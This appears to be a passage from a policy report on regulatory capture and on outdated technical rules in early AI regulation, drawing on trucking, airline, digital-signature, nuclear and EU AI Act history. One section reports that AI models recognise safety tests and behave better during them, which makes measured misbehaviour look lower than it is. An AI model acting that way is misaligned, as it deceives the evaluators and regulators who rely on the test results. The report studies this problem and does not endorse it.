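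On June 12 the Commerce Department used a stronger power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

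This does not look like Anthropic capturing the government, since the company lost sales and its competitors had 19 days to win its customers. But a company can benefit from official discretion without writing the rules. It may only need better relations with the officials who use that discretion. Export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary court review, whereas even the Civil Aeronautics Board held public hearings before it refused an airline a route. Outsiders would therefore have trouble finding out whether a competitor had influenced an export-control decision.

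Amodei's June proposal could limit this discretion by restricting the government to four risks and requiring evidence from outside tests. It could also make the power permanent and easier to use. The larger effect would depend on details such as how quickly a court could review a decision and whether officials had to publish their reasons.

### How close the proposals come to a cartel

The railways and airlines needed several legal powers to maintain their cartels. The AI proposals contain some of these powers, but no single arrangement combines them all.

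| Arrangement | Entry control | Limits on output | Antitrust immunity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's license, 2023 | Yes, above a capability threshold | No general limit | No | Agency could revoke the license |
| Amodei's testing law, June 2026 | Partial: government could block a model | Only for models it judged unsafe | No | Government |
| Amodei's pacing plans, September and November 2026 | Government could block training or release | Yes, speed limits | Some coordination would need government support | Voluntary at first, then by law |
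| SAFA | None in law, but buyers might require its approval | None announced | None | Not yet decided |
| White House accord | No | No | No | None |
| Federal testing framework | Not formally | Possible delay of up to 30 days | No | Voluntary |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Government could withdraw a model | Two models for 19 days | No | Legally binding |

The pacing plans come closest. Combined with an antitrust exemption and a standards body run by the leading companies, they could let those companies slow competition among themselves and influence who else competes. The plans still would not allow companies to fix prices, and customers could switch to models outside the agreement, including Chinese ones. That would limit the leading companies' profits, but it would also give them a reason to ask for restrictions on foreign and open models.

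David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI. He had accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, arguing that the company was spreading fear and that the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want to protect their position and block new competitors. The timing supports this, since the companies asked for tests and speed limits after reaching the frontier without them.

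Defenders can point out that the strictest duties would fall on the companies asking for them. Anthropic started giving outside evaluators access before any law required it, and in November Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would gain little from slowing down alone. Still, companies may lose less from these steps than they would gain from a law that binds everyone. The steps may also help them attract customers and employees, and Amodei writes that Anthropic's safety practices have helped it recruit.

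Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the industry moved policy away from the public interest. AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, which gave legislators a reason to consider outside testing regardless of who asked for it. The case for letting developers set their own pace, or decide which competitors' models need testing, is much weaker. Other critics think self-regulation would do too little. Bill Gates said in September it was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

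Some people who distrust regulators prefer private standards. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House would control. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the companies' voluntary commitments with the White House in many ways a positive step. Private standards reduce the risk of political favoritism, but Stigler's worry about entry applies to them too if the largest companies control them. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions until 1975, and for the last four decades of that period the SEC had the power to stop them.

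Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition makes it harder to say that the whole industry wants protection. Both had commercial reasons to object. Meta has published open models that strict security rules could prohibit, and Nvidia sells chips to both leaders and challengers, so a slower race could reduce its sales. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might still benefit from the rules they requested. But when large companies disagreed over the draft executive order, the opponents won, and the government left the industry to write its own standards.

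## How early rules can fix an immature technical approach in law

The licenses and standards that AI companies proposed in 2026 would all need a technical test to identify dangerous models. Researchers are still inventing and discarding such tests. If a legislature wrote one of today's tests into law, developers might have to keep passing it long after specialists had stopped trusting it, even if nobody had lobbied for the rule.

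### How a rule outlives its method

Suppose a law requires AI developers to hire an auditor to run a particular safety test every year. The test is the best available, so the rule is sensible. Developers build tools to pass it, auditors train staff to run it, and customers start asking for the results. Three years later researchers publish a better test, but compliance with the law still depends on the old one.

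The law also makes the better test more expensive to adopt. Say the old test costs $1 million a year, while the new one costs $1.2 million and finds twice as many faults. A developer free to choose could switch for an extra $200,000, but one bound by the law must keep paying for the old test, so adding the new one costs the full $1.2 million. If few developers buy the new test, its inventors have less money to improve it and less evidence to show legislators.

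By the time a rule is out of date, some people have a stake in keeping it. Auditors have trained for it, and developers that have already paid to comply may prefer it to a new expense. If they lobby to keep it against the public interest, this becomes capture, although they didn't cause the rule to go out of date.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) warns that early regulation may lock in early designs. US agencies struggle to correct such mistakes, Dickinson adds, because changing a rule now involves so many procedures and legal risks that they often issue informal guidance instead. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm, which doesn't name any technology. Such law remains applicable as technology changes, but it mostly operates after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be catastrophic.

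To prove that a law locked in a method, one must show that a better method existed and that people kept using the old one because of the law. An outdated rule alone is not enough. Utah's digital signature law and U.S. nuclear reactor rules each meet only part of this standard.

### Utah's Digital Signature Act

In March 1995 Utah adopted the first comprehensive state law on digital signatures. It addressed a real problem, since anyone could forge an email and the legal status of electronic contracts was arguably uncertain.

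The Act relied on public-key cryptography. A signer, Alice, has a private key that she keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone can look up. Her software reduces a contract to a short code and encrypts the code with her private key. The recipient, Bob, decrypts it with her public key and compares it with a code he computes from the contract himself. If the codes match, nobody has altered the text since someone with Alice's private key signed it. A company called a certification authority checks Alice's identity and issues a certificate linking her to the public key.

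*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) describes how much of this arrangement Utah wrote into law. The Act endorsed X.509, an international format for certificates. It created state licenses for certification authorities and required yearly audits of those it licensed. Licensing was voluntary, but a signature backed by a licensed authority had legal advantages in a dispute. The first version limited licenses to lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies, and some public bodies. Legislators removed that barrier to entry a year later.

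The Act also settled who would pay for fraud. Biddle objected that people who used digital signatures faced potentially unlimited losses, while the Act in effect capped what a certification authority might have to pay. By contrast, federal law limited a cardholder's liability for a stolen credit card to $50.

Other legislatures began copying the Act before anyone had tested it. By 1996, more than ten states were developing similar laws and another half-dozen governments had asked Utah officials about it, according to Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World*. Around the same time, Froomkin (1996) noted in *The Essential Role of Trusted Third Parties in Electronic Commerce* that nobody had yet qualified for a Utah license. The state activated its first licensed authority on November 19, 1997, according to Jueneman's *Re: Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust* (1997).

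A few companies did have a commercial interest in the law. Critics quoted in FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* pointed out that a few firms owned the patents on public-key cryptography. The first licensed authority belonged to a bank, and CertCo, a New York company, supplied its technology. Nextgov's *CertCo Leverages Utah Digital Signature Deal* (1997) valued the deal at almost $50,000 and reported that CertCo saw it as a first stake in the state government market.

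In 1994, Alan Asay advised the legislative committee on who should get licenses. He later became CertCo's legal counsel, and American Banker's *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID* quoted him praising the law. This shows how expertise moves between government and industry, but it does not show that CertCo shaped the Act, because the company did not exist until December 1996.

Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, concluded that the number of internet contracts relying on digital signature certificates was trivially small, if not zero. Online shops used the existing credit card system, and businesses that regularly traded with each other set security rules by contract. The same kind of cryptography succeeded in SSL, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website without asking the user to manage a key. Utah's legislators had chosen a useful technology but wrongly predicted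 how people would use it.

The US Congress took a different approach in the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000). The act bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because it is electronic. A state may adopt a model law called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act or write its own rules, but those rules may not give one signature technology a higher legal status than others. Winn defended the model law because anyone who wants to enforce an electronic contract must prove that the other party signed it. Businesses therefore have a reason to look for better security, and legislators do not have to choose it for them.

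Utah took six more years to repeal its Act. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made the state's own role as a certification authority optional. By mid-May 2002, a new state service using digital certificates had served one rural business, with four more due that week, according to *Utah Uses Digital Signatures To Eat It's Own Dog Food*. *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) welcomed a state senator's plan to repeal the law because nobody was using it. The 2006 repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, also amended twelve other sections of state law, including some on notaries, companies and controlled substances. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the Act's downfall to the neutral laws of 2000 and the technology's failure to catch on.

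The Act therefore fixed a method in law but not in practice. It probably did little harm, because people could ignore it. If Utah had required these signatures for every online sale, businesses would have had to buy certificates that their customers did not want.

Two lawyers debated this risk in the 1990s. In *Legislating Market Winners*, Biddle (1997) wanted legislatures only to remove specific barriers to electronic commerce and let the market choose the technology. Melling, in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, replied that legislators could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that people could replace by contract. Biddle was right that legislators were backing a method before they knew whether people wanted it. But the limited harm in Utah supports Melling's view that an early technical law is much less dangerous if people can opt out.

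### Why light-water reactors won

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate nuclear power even though some specialists considered other designs better. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this to increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as people build and use it. A design with an early lead can therefore stay ahead of one with more potential.

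Suppose design A costs $100 million for the first plant, design B costs $90 million, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. After 16 plants, A costs about $66 million. A utility buying one plant will choose A over an untried B at $90 million, even though B would also fall to about $59 million after 16 plants. American reactor costs rose for many years, so falling costs cannot explain the success of light-water reactors. Utilities and manufacturers still had more experience with them and knew more about how to run them.

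In Cowan's account, light water reactors gained their early lead largely because the US Navy developed them to power submarines. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted a ship's reactor for the first US civilian nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Milton Shaw, who led that work, became head of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) reactor development division in 1964. Without this support, the outcome might have been different; in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring Light Water*.

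Manufacturers increased the lead by selling 14 plants at fixed prices and taking heavy losses on them. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that these low prices led many utilities to underestimate what later plants would cost. Utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before they knew the actual costs of the earliest commercial plants.

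The detailed safety rules came after most of this had happened. The AEC adopted general design criteria for water-cooled plants in 1971, when utilities had already ordered dozens of them. Its rules also did not exclude other designs, since it licensed a gas-cooled plant, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, in 1973. Light water also spread to countries where American rules did not apply. France, for example, abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favor of light water in 1969, though American regulators' approval of light water may have reassured French officials.

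Regulation probably made light-water reactors harder to replace. The AEC's rules on emergency cooling assumed a water-cooled reactor with fuel in tubes made of a particular zirconium alloy. When a manufacturer developed a newer alloy called M5, plants needed exemptions to use it. A company with a completely different reactor has had to work out which of hundreds of requirements make sense for it and request exemptions from the rest. Congress tried to fix this in 2019 by giving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until the end of 2027 to write rules that could fit any design.

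The history of reactors is therefore better evidence about government support than about regulation. The Navy and the AEC's development program helped light-water reactors take the lead, and the rules later made it more expensive to compete with them. A government that buys large amounts of one kind of AI system, or pays to develop it, could entrench that system even if it never regulates AI.

### When training computation stops being a good guide

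The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was outdated before it became law. It regulated AI by use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. The long negotiations gave them time to notice the problem. If they had passed the draft quickly, they would have had to amend a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

The added rules have their own weakness because they use training computation to estimate how dangerous a model might be. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold ignores the computation a model uses when it answers a question. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had the same gap. Developers have learned to get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring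 10²⁶ training operations in one design might require only 10²⁴ in one that computes more at run time.

The threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, which can vary widely. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion text fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU limit. Producing each fragment of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹, so a short answer of 1,000 fragments takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 fragments each time, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 10,000 times as many. It may solve problems this way that it could not solve with a short answer, but its training total is the same.

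Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", which passes on some of the teacher's abilities. A student with 20 billion active parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the EU limit. That total excludes the teacher's training, which might have taken 10²⁶ operations. In 2025 New York's legislature tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a clause covers only distillation, and developers may find other ways to stay under the limit.

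The thresholds remain useful despite these gaps. Companies at the frontier still train very large models and also use a great deal of computation at run time, so a threshold will continue to catch most of them. It is more likely to miss a developer that gets close to the frontier with relatively little training computation. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add checks on how people use models.

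An outdated threshold matters less if regulators can extend the rules to models it misses. The European Commission can do this for individual models, but in California, a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the state's AI safety law, however capable its models are.

A law that required a particular method of governing run-time computation could also fix an immature technique in place. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor models in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits. Large providers already use the basic technology for fifteen, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable government running its own models. Many would also have little effect on models run on personal computers.

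### Tests that models can recognize

Mandatory safety tests have another weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which made pre-release testing less reliable.

The same month, Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had begun testing an early version for signs that it was pursuing goals Anthropic did not intend. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little from the results without much more work and declined to give a formal assessment.

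A model that recognizes tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks and unrecognized tests, but in only 0.1 percent of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.59 percent, about an eighth of the true rate. If a later model recognizes 99 percent, the measured rate falls to about 0.15 percent. The later model looks about four times safer even though it behaves just as badly in real use. Under a law that required a measured rate below 0.5 percent, the later model would pass and the earlier one would fail.

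Car emissions tests had a similar problem. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory under a fixed driving pattern, and Volkswagen installed software that recognized the pattern and reduced pollution during the test. US regulators exposed this in 2015, and the EU added tests on real roads in 2017. Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so regulators can't rely on punishing dishonest companies to solve that problem.

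Tests of what a model can do, such as helping to make a weapon, are less affected by this problem. Testers can train the model to perform as well as it can, although it might still perform below its ability. Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to fix, and researchers will probably have to keep changing them. The EU's AI Act allows for this by requiring developers to evaluate the most powerful models with methods that reflect "the state of the art", without naming a test.

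### Instructions, results or published plans

A prescriptive technical rule tells companies which method to use, while a performance standard sets a result and lets companies decide how to reach it. A law can also require companies to publish and follow their own safety methods, as California's does.

| Kind of rule | Example | When a better method appears | Who works out the details |
|---|---|---|---|
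| Prescriptive | Utah's rules for licensed certification authorities | Officials must change the rule | Mostly legislators and officials |
| Performance standard | Federal law lets agencies require electronic records to be accurate and accessible | Companies can switch if they can prove the result | Companies, along with whoever designs the test |
| Duty to publish and follow one's own methods | California's AI safety frameworks | Companies revise their documents | Companies |

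Prescriptive rules are the most likely to go out of date. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, cites bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion services remind users that they are talking to an AI, in some cases every hour. Nobody knows whether this works, and users may learn to ignore the reminders. Frazier also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned that "it is just very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology advances rapidly. But prescriptive rules are easy to check and leave companies less room to interpret them in their own favor.

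A performance standard avoids naming a method only if officials can measure the result directly. They can check whether an electronic record is readable and unaltered, but they can't judge an AI model's safety by waiting to see whether it causes a catastrophe. A rule that a model must be "acceptably safe" therefore needs a substitute measure, such as a test score, and officials can then reintroduce the old test through guidance. Regulators had the same problem with emissions limits, which they set in grams of pollution but could measure only by specifying a driving pattern.

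New Zealand's building code shows how a performance standard can fail. In the early 1990s the government replaced many detailed construction rules with general requirements, including that buildings keep out water. Builders adopted new kinds of cladding, and officials approved many of them without enough evidence that they would last. Thousands of homes leaked and rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Poor design and inspection also contributed, but the flexible code relied on officials to judge new methods, and many lacked the ability to do so.

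Rules that require companies to publish how they test their models are the least likely to become outdated, because a company can replace an old test without waiting for a legislature. These rules also give companies the most discretion, so a company can choose tests that its models are likely to pass. Because the choice is published, outside experts can at least criticize it.

Flexible wording reduces the risk of freezing a bad method into law, but it makes capture easier because somebody has to decide what "state of the art" means, and the leading developers employ many of the people who know. In the EU, the argument over its meaning moved from a public debate in Parliament to the drafting of a technical code, where model developers had special access. General liability law only partly avoids this problem, because courts often consider an industry's usual practice when they decide whether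 a company took reasonable care.

Vague rules can also be harder for small companies to follow. Google can pay specialists to work out what "state of the art" requires and to defend their answer to a regulator. A start-up under the same rule might prefer clear instructions, even if they are slightly out of date.

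## How long captured or faulty rules last and what ends them

A captured or outdated rule does more harm the longer it lasts. American transport regulation lasted about four decades and continued long after economists had shown what it cost. Early AI rules look much less durable so far. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order 15 months after it was issued, and the EU postponed large parts of its AI Act before they applied.

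### Decades between criticism and reform

| Regime | Began | First strong criticism | Main reform | Years from criticism to reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking regulation | 1935 | 1935, when the economist James C. Nelson began a series of critical articles | 1980 | 45 |
| Airline regulation | 1938 | 1951, when a Senate committee accused the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) of oppressing low-fare carriers | 1978 | 27 |
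| Atomic Energy Commission's dual role | 1946, with private reactors from 1954 | 1956, in the dispute over a reactor near Detroit | 1974 | 18 |

Which criticism to count as the first is debatable. President Kennedy asked Congress to loosen freight regulation in 1962, and counting from then would make the trucking delay 18 years. Counting from Levine's 1965 comparison of air fares would cut the airline delay to 13 years, still three times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

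The 1980 date also understates how long trucking regulation lasted, because that year's law removed only some of the controls. Truckers still had to file their rates, and most states kept their own restrictions. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) lasted until January 1, 1996, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Reports of Motor Carriers* (1998). Truckers' antitrust immunity for setting rates together, which dated from 1948, did not fully end until 2008.

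The table includes only regimes that have ended, so it may make bad rules look shorter-lived than they are. The Jones Act of 1920, for example, still reserves shipping between US ports for American-built vessels, despite decades of criticism from economists.

### The transitional gains trap

In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock explained why such privileges are hard to repeal, a problem he called the transitional gains trap. The first owners of a privilege profit from it, but when they sell, the price includes the profits that buyers expect. Later owners therefore earn only an ordinary return, yet they lose heavily if the government abolishes the privilege.

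In *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, Kafoglis imagines a trucker who would accept a 10 percent return but earns 12 percent because regulators allow high rates. On $80,000 of equipment, the trucker makes $9,600 a year, $1,600 more than a 10 percent return would bring. An investor who wants 10 percent would pay $16,000 for a permit that brings in that extra $1,600 a year.

Suppose the trucker now sells the equipment and the permit for $96,000. The buyer also makes $9,600 a year, but that is only a 10 percent return on the purchase price. If Congress then opens the market and profits fall to $8,000, the business is worth $80,000. The seller keeps the gain, while the buyer has lost $16,000 and never earned more than an ordinary return.

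Trucking permits sold for large sums. Kafoglis examined 43 that were sold without trucks or other assets between 1967 and 1971. Their owners had bought them for a total of $776,800, held them for about ten years on average, and sold them for $3,844,100. After inflation, their value had grown by 13 percent a year. In 1976, permits that Associated Transport had listed in its accounts at $976,000 sold at auction for $20.6 million.

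These prices reflect more than monopoly profit. Kafoglis acknowledged that truckers also bought permits to connect awkward routes that the ICC's own restrictions had created. His sample of 43 sales is also small, and Kamerschen and Paul (1978) argued in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking* that many of his stronger conclusions were unproven. But events after 1980 support his main point. Once permits became easy to get, their value fell almost to zero, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

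The truckers' association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought deregulation. Union drivers had a stake in the old system too, since they earned about 50 percent more than comparable workers in other industries. Together, the two groups prevented Congress from abolishing all the controls.

One way out of the trap is to compensate the people who would lose. *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (Leech 1981) examined several ways to compensate truckers. In 1981 Congress chose a partial remedy, letting companies deduct the cost of their permits from taxable income over five years. At the 46 percent corporate tax rate, a company that had paid $1 million for its permits could save up to $460,000. A company that had received its permit free in 1935 had no cost to deduct, so the relief went to companies that had bought their permits, which are the losers in Tullock's argument.

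Tullock's theory does not explain every delay. Nobody could buy or sell the Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting duties, yet they lasted for 18 years after the Detroit dispute. Utah took eleven years to repeal a digital signature law that hardly anyone used. Legislators have limited time and little reason to use it fixing a harmless mistake.

An AI law could create something like a trucking permit. If the government licensed only a few companies to train frontier models, their share prices would rise because they were protected from competition. Pension funds and employees who later bought shares would lose money if Congress opened the market. The state disclosure laws create much less of this problem, because they do not stop anyone from competing with the companies they cover.

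### How airline deregulation succeeded

The fare studies by Levine, Jordan and Keeler had little political effect until Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the CAB in 1975. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, helped organize them. The cheap flights within California and Texas gave the senators a comparison that any passenger could understand.

The board's record was hard to defend. World Airways had applied in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board considered the application for more than six years and then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date. Inflation was high, so lower fares appealed to voters. The reform attracted both liberals who wanted to help consumers and conservatives who disliked regulation.

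In 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, to chair the board. Kahn approved discounts and let more airlines onto each route, using the same broad discretion the board had used to keep competitors out. In November of that year, Congress freed air cargo from most controls, a less controversial step that let Federal Express fly larger planes.

The Airline Deregulation Act passed the House by 363 votes to 8 and the Senate by 83 to 9, and President Carter signed it on October 24, 1978. Applicants no longer had to prove that the public needed a new service, and opponents had to show that it would do harm. The act removed control over routes by the end of 1981 and over fares a year later. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985. Safety regulation stayed with the Federal Aviation Administration.

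Trucking followed a similar course. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed ICC commissioners who favored competition, and Moore dates the start of deregulation to 1978, two years before Congress acted. According to Econlib, the commissioners were going to open the industry anyway, so Congress legislated partly to limit what they did.

The resulting law reduced what a new trucking company had to prove to enter the market. Breen (1982) explains in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* that a newcomer previously had to show that existing service was inadequate and that its own would not harm existing carriers. After 1980 it had to show only that its service met a public need or demand. Competitors could still object, but harm to their business was no longer enough to block an application.

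Researchers disagree about why the industries failed to stop deregulation. The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in 1985 that economists' ideas and determined leaders overcame well-organized opponents. The economist Sam Peltzman suggested in 1989 that some industries had less to defend by the time of deregulation because rising costs had consumed their extra profits. His explanation fits the airlines, which had spent much of that money on half-empty flights. United, one of the largest airlines, even supported deregulation. The explanation fits trucking poorly, since trucking permits were still valuable.

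### What the reforms were worth

In 1986 Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, estimated that airline deregulation gained travelers about $6 billion a year and airlines about $2.5 billion, in 1977 dollars. They compared the actual fares and schedules of 1977 with their estimate of what deregulated airlines would have offered that year. A simple comparison of fares before and after deregulation would have been misleading, because fuel prices and the wider economy had changed since 1978. They used a statistical model of travelers' choices to put a dollar value on lower fares, shorter trips and more frequent flights.

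Winston's 1993 survey of research on several deregulated industries put the total gain from deregulation at $36 billion to $46 billion a year, in 1990 dollars. Airlines and their passengers received about $14 billion to $20 billion of this. Deregulation cost trucking companies almost $5 billion a year, the kind of loss Tullock described, but their customers gained about $15 billion.

These figures depend on estimates of what would have happened if regulation had continued, and they include some transfers from workers. Econlib reports that the pay of truck drivers and their helpers fell by more than 10 percent relative to wages elsewhere, which helped companies cut their rates.

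### An executive order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Among other things, the order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14179, described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

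Biden's order was easy to revoke because it was an executive order, whereas no president could have abolished the CAB alone. The order's short life is therefore weak evidence of how long an act of Congress would last. Regulators in older fields also reverse course. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites the US rules for deciding which financial companies need extra supervision. Officials tightened these rules in 2023 and proposed partly undoing the change in 2026.

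Federal interest in testing also continued after the revocation, and Trump signed his own order on access to frontier models 17 months later. That order called for a voluntary framework, whereas Biden's reporting rules were compulsory.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so the changes to it are a better comparison. It entered into force in August 2024, with different parts due to apply over the following three years. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a law to amend it, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. The amendments took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

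White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main changes:

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | Rules apply from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
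| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Simpler paperwork and lower penalties | Small and medium-sized firms | Also somewhat larger firms |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products fall under those rules. But the parts of the Act that matter most for frontier AI survived. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and it gave wider powers to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of those models.

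The official reason for the delay was that the standards and institutions needed to apply the law were not ready. The Act lets companies show compliance by following technical standards, which European standards bodies were supposed to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators added that many national authorities were late and that keeping the old date could greatly increase costs. The Commission also presented the changes as part of a broader campaign to make Europe more competitive.

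Companies had asked for much of this. The Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with lobbying papers. Meta wanted a pause in applying the Act. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after the standards appeared. Google wanted developers of all AI systems and models to be allowed to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the final law allows this where strictly necessary. The two campaign groups put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up by a third in two years.

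The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to a decision that standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had also proposed, as DigitalEurope wanted, that companies no longer have to publicly register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The May deal kept a registration duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

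The scale of the lobbying and the match between what lobbyists requested and what they got make it plausible that capture weakened the rules. Critics quoted in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech. But the missing standards were a real problem, and legislators might have delayed the rules even without lobbying. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require evidence that the delay harmed the public more than confused enforcement would have.

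Some critics think the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls its changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained time. DigitalEurope called the delay "a necessary pause to enable real simplification", which implies that it expected to ask for further simplification.

A temporary delay can have permanent effects. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. The extra 12 to 16 months therefore let more products avoid the rules. This resembles the 1935 clause that let existing truckers continue operating, and it could give established products an advantage over later ones. The advantage may be small in AI, where developers often redesign their products.

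### Are AI rules easier to weaken?

AI rules have so far changed sooner than trucking rules did. Biden's executive order on AI lasted 15 months, and the EU amended its AI Act within two years, while truckers kept their protection for 45. But trucking companies defended rules that kept out competitors, whereas most large technology companies opposed the AI rules that governments withdrew or delayed. In both cases the industry got much of what it wanted, so the difference may have little to do with AI. A licensing law that the leading developers supported could last as long as the trucking rules did.

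When legislators postponed the EU's high-risk rules, nobody had yet built a business around them and no investor had paid for protection under them. The trucking and airline regimes, by contrast, were decades old when Congress dismantled them. It would be fairer to compare the EU rules with those laws in their first two or three years, when they were also new and contested.

It is also impossible to tell from a few young laws how long AI laws usually last. Suppose legislatures pass four laws, each with a 5 percent chance of repeal every year. The chance that all four survive their first year is 81 percent. If the yearly chance of repeal is 20 percent instead, the chance that all four survive is still 41 percent. A year without a repeal would be unsurprising in either case, although laws of the first kind would typically last about four times as long.

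The Omnibus is partly reassuring for people worried about immature rules, because it shows that a large legislature can change a technical law quickly when the supporting standards are not ready. It is less reassuring for people who want safeguards in place before companies grow stronger, since passing the law early did not guarantee that it would apply on time. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk rules again, lobbying will be a much more likely explanation than it was for this delay.

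## Designing early AI rules to resist capture

Legislators can make capturing an early AI rule less rewarding and easier to notice, even though they cannot stop companies from lobbying. Most of the features that might help have been used in other industries. The best evidence concerns auditors, because researchers in India tested a reform of the audit market in a randomized experiment.

### Powers to leave out

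The simplest protection against capture that keeps out new competitors is to give officials no power over who may enter a market, what firms charge or how much they produce. Without these powers, an agency could not protect established firms as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. The cheap flights within California and Texas showed that safety rules do not depend on such powers.

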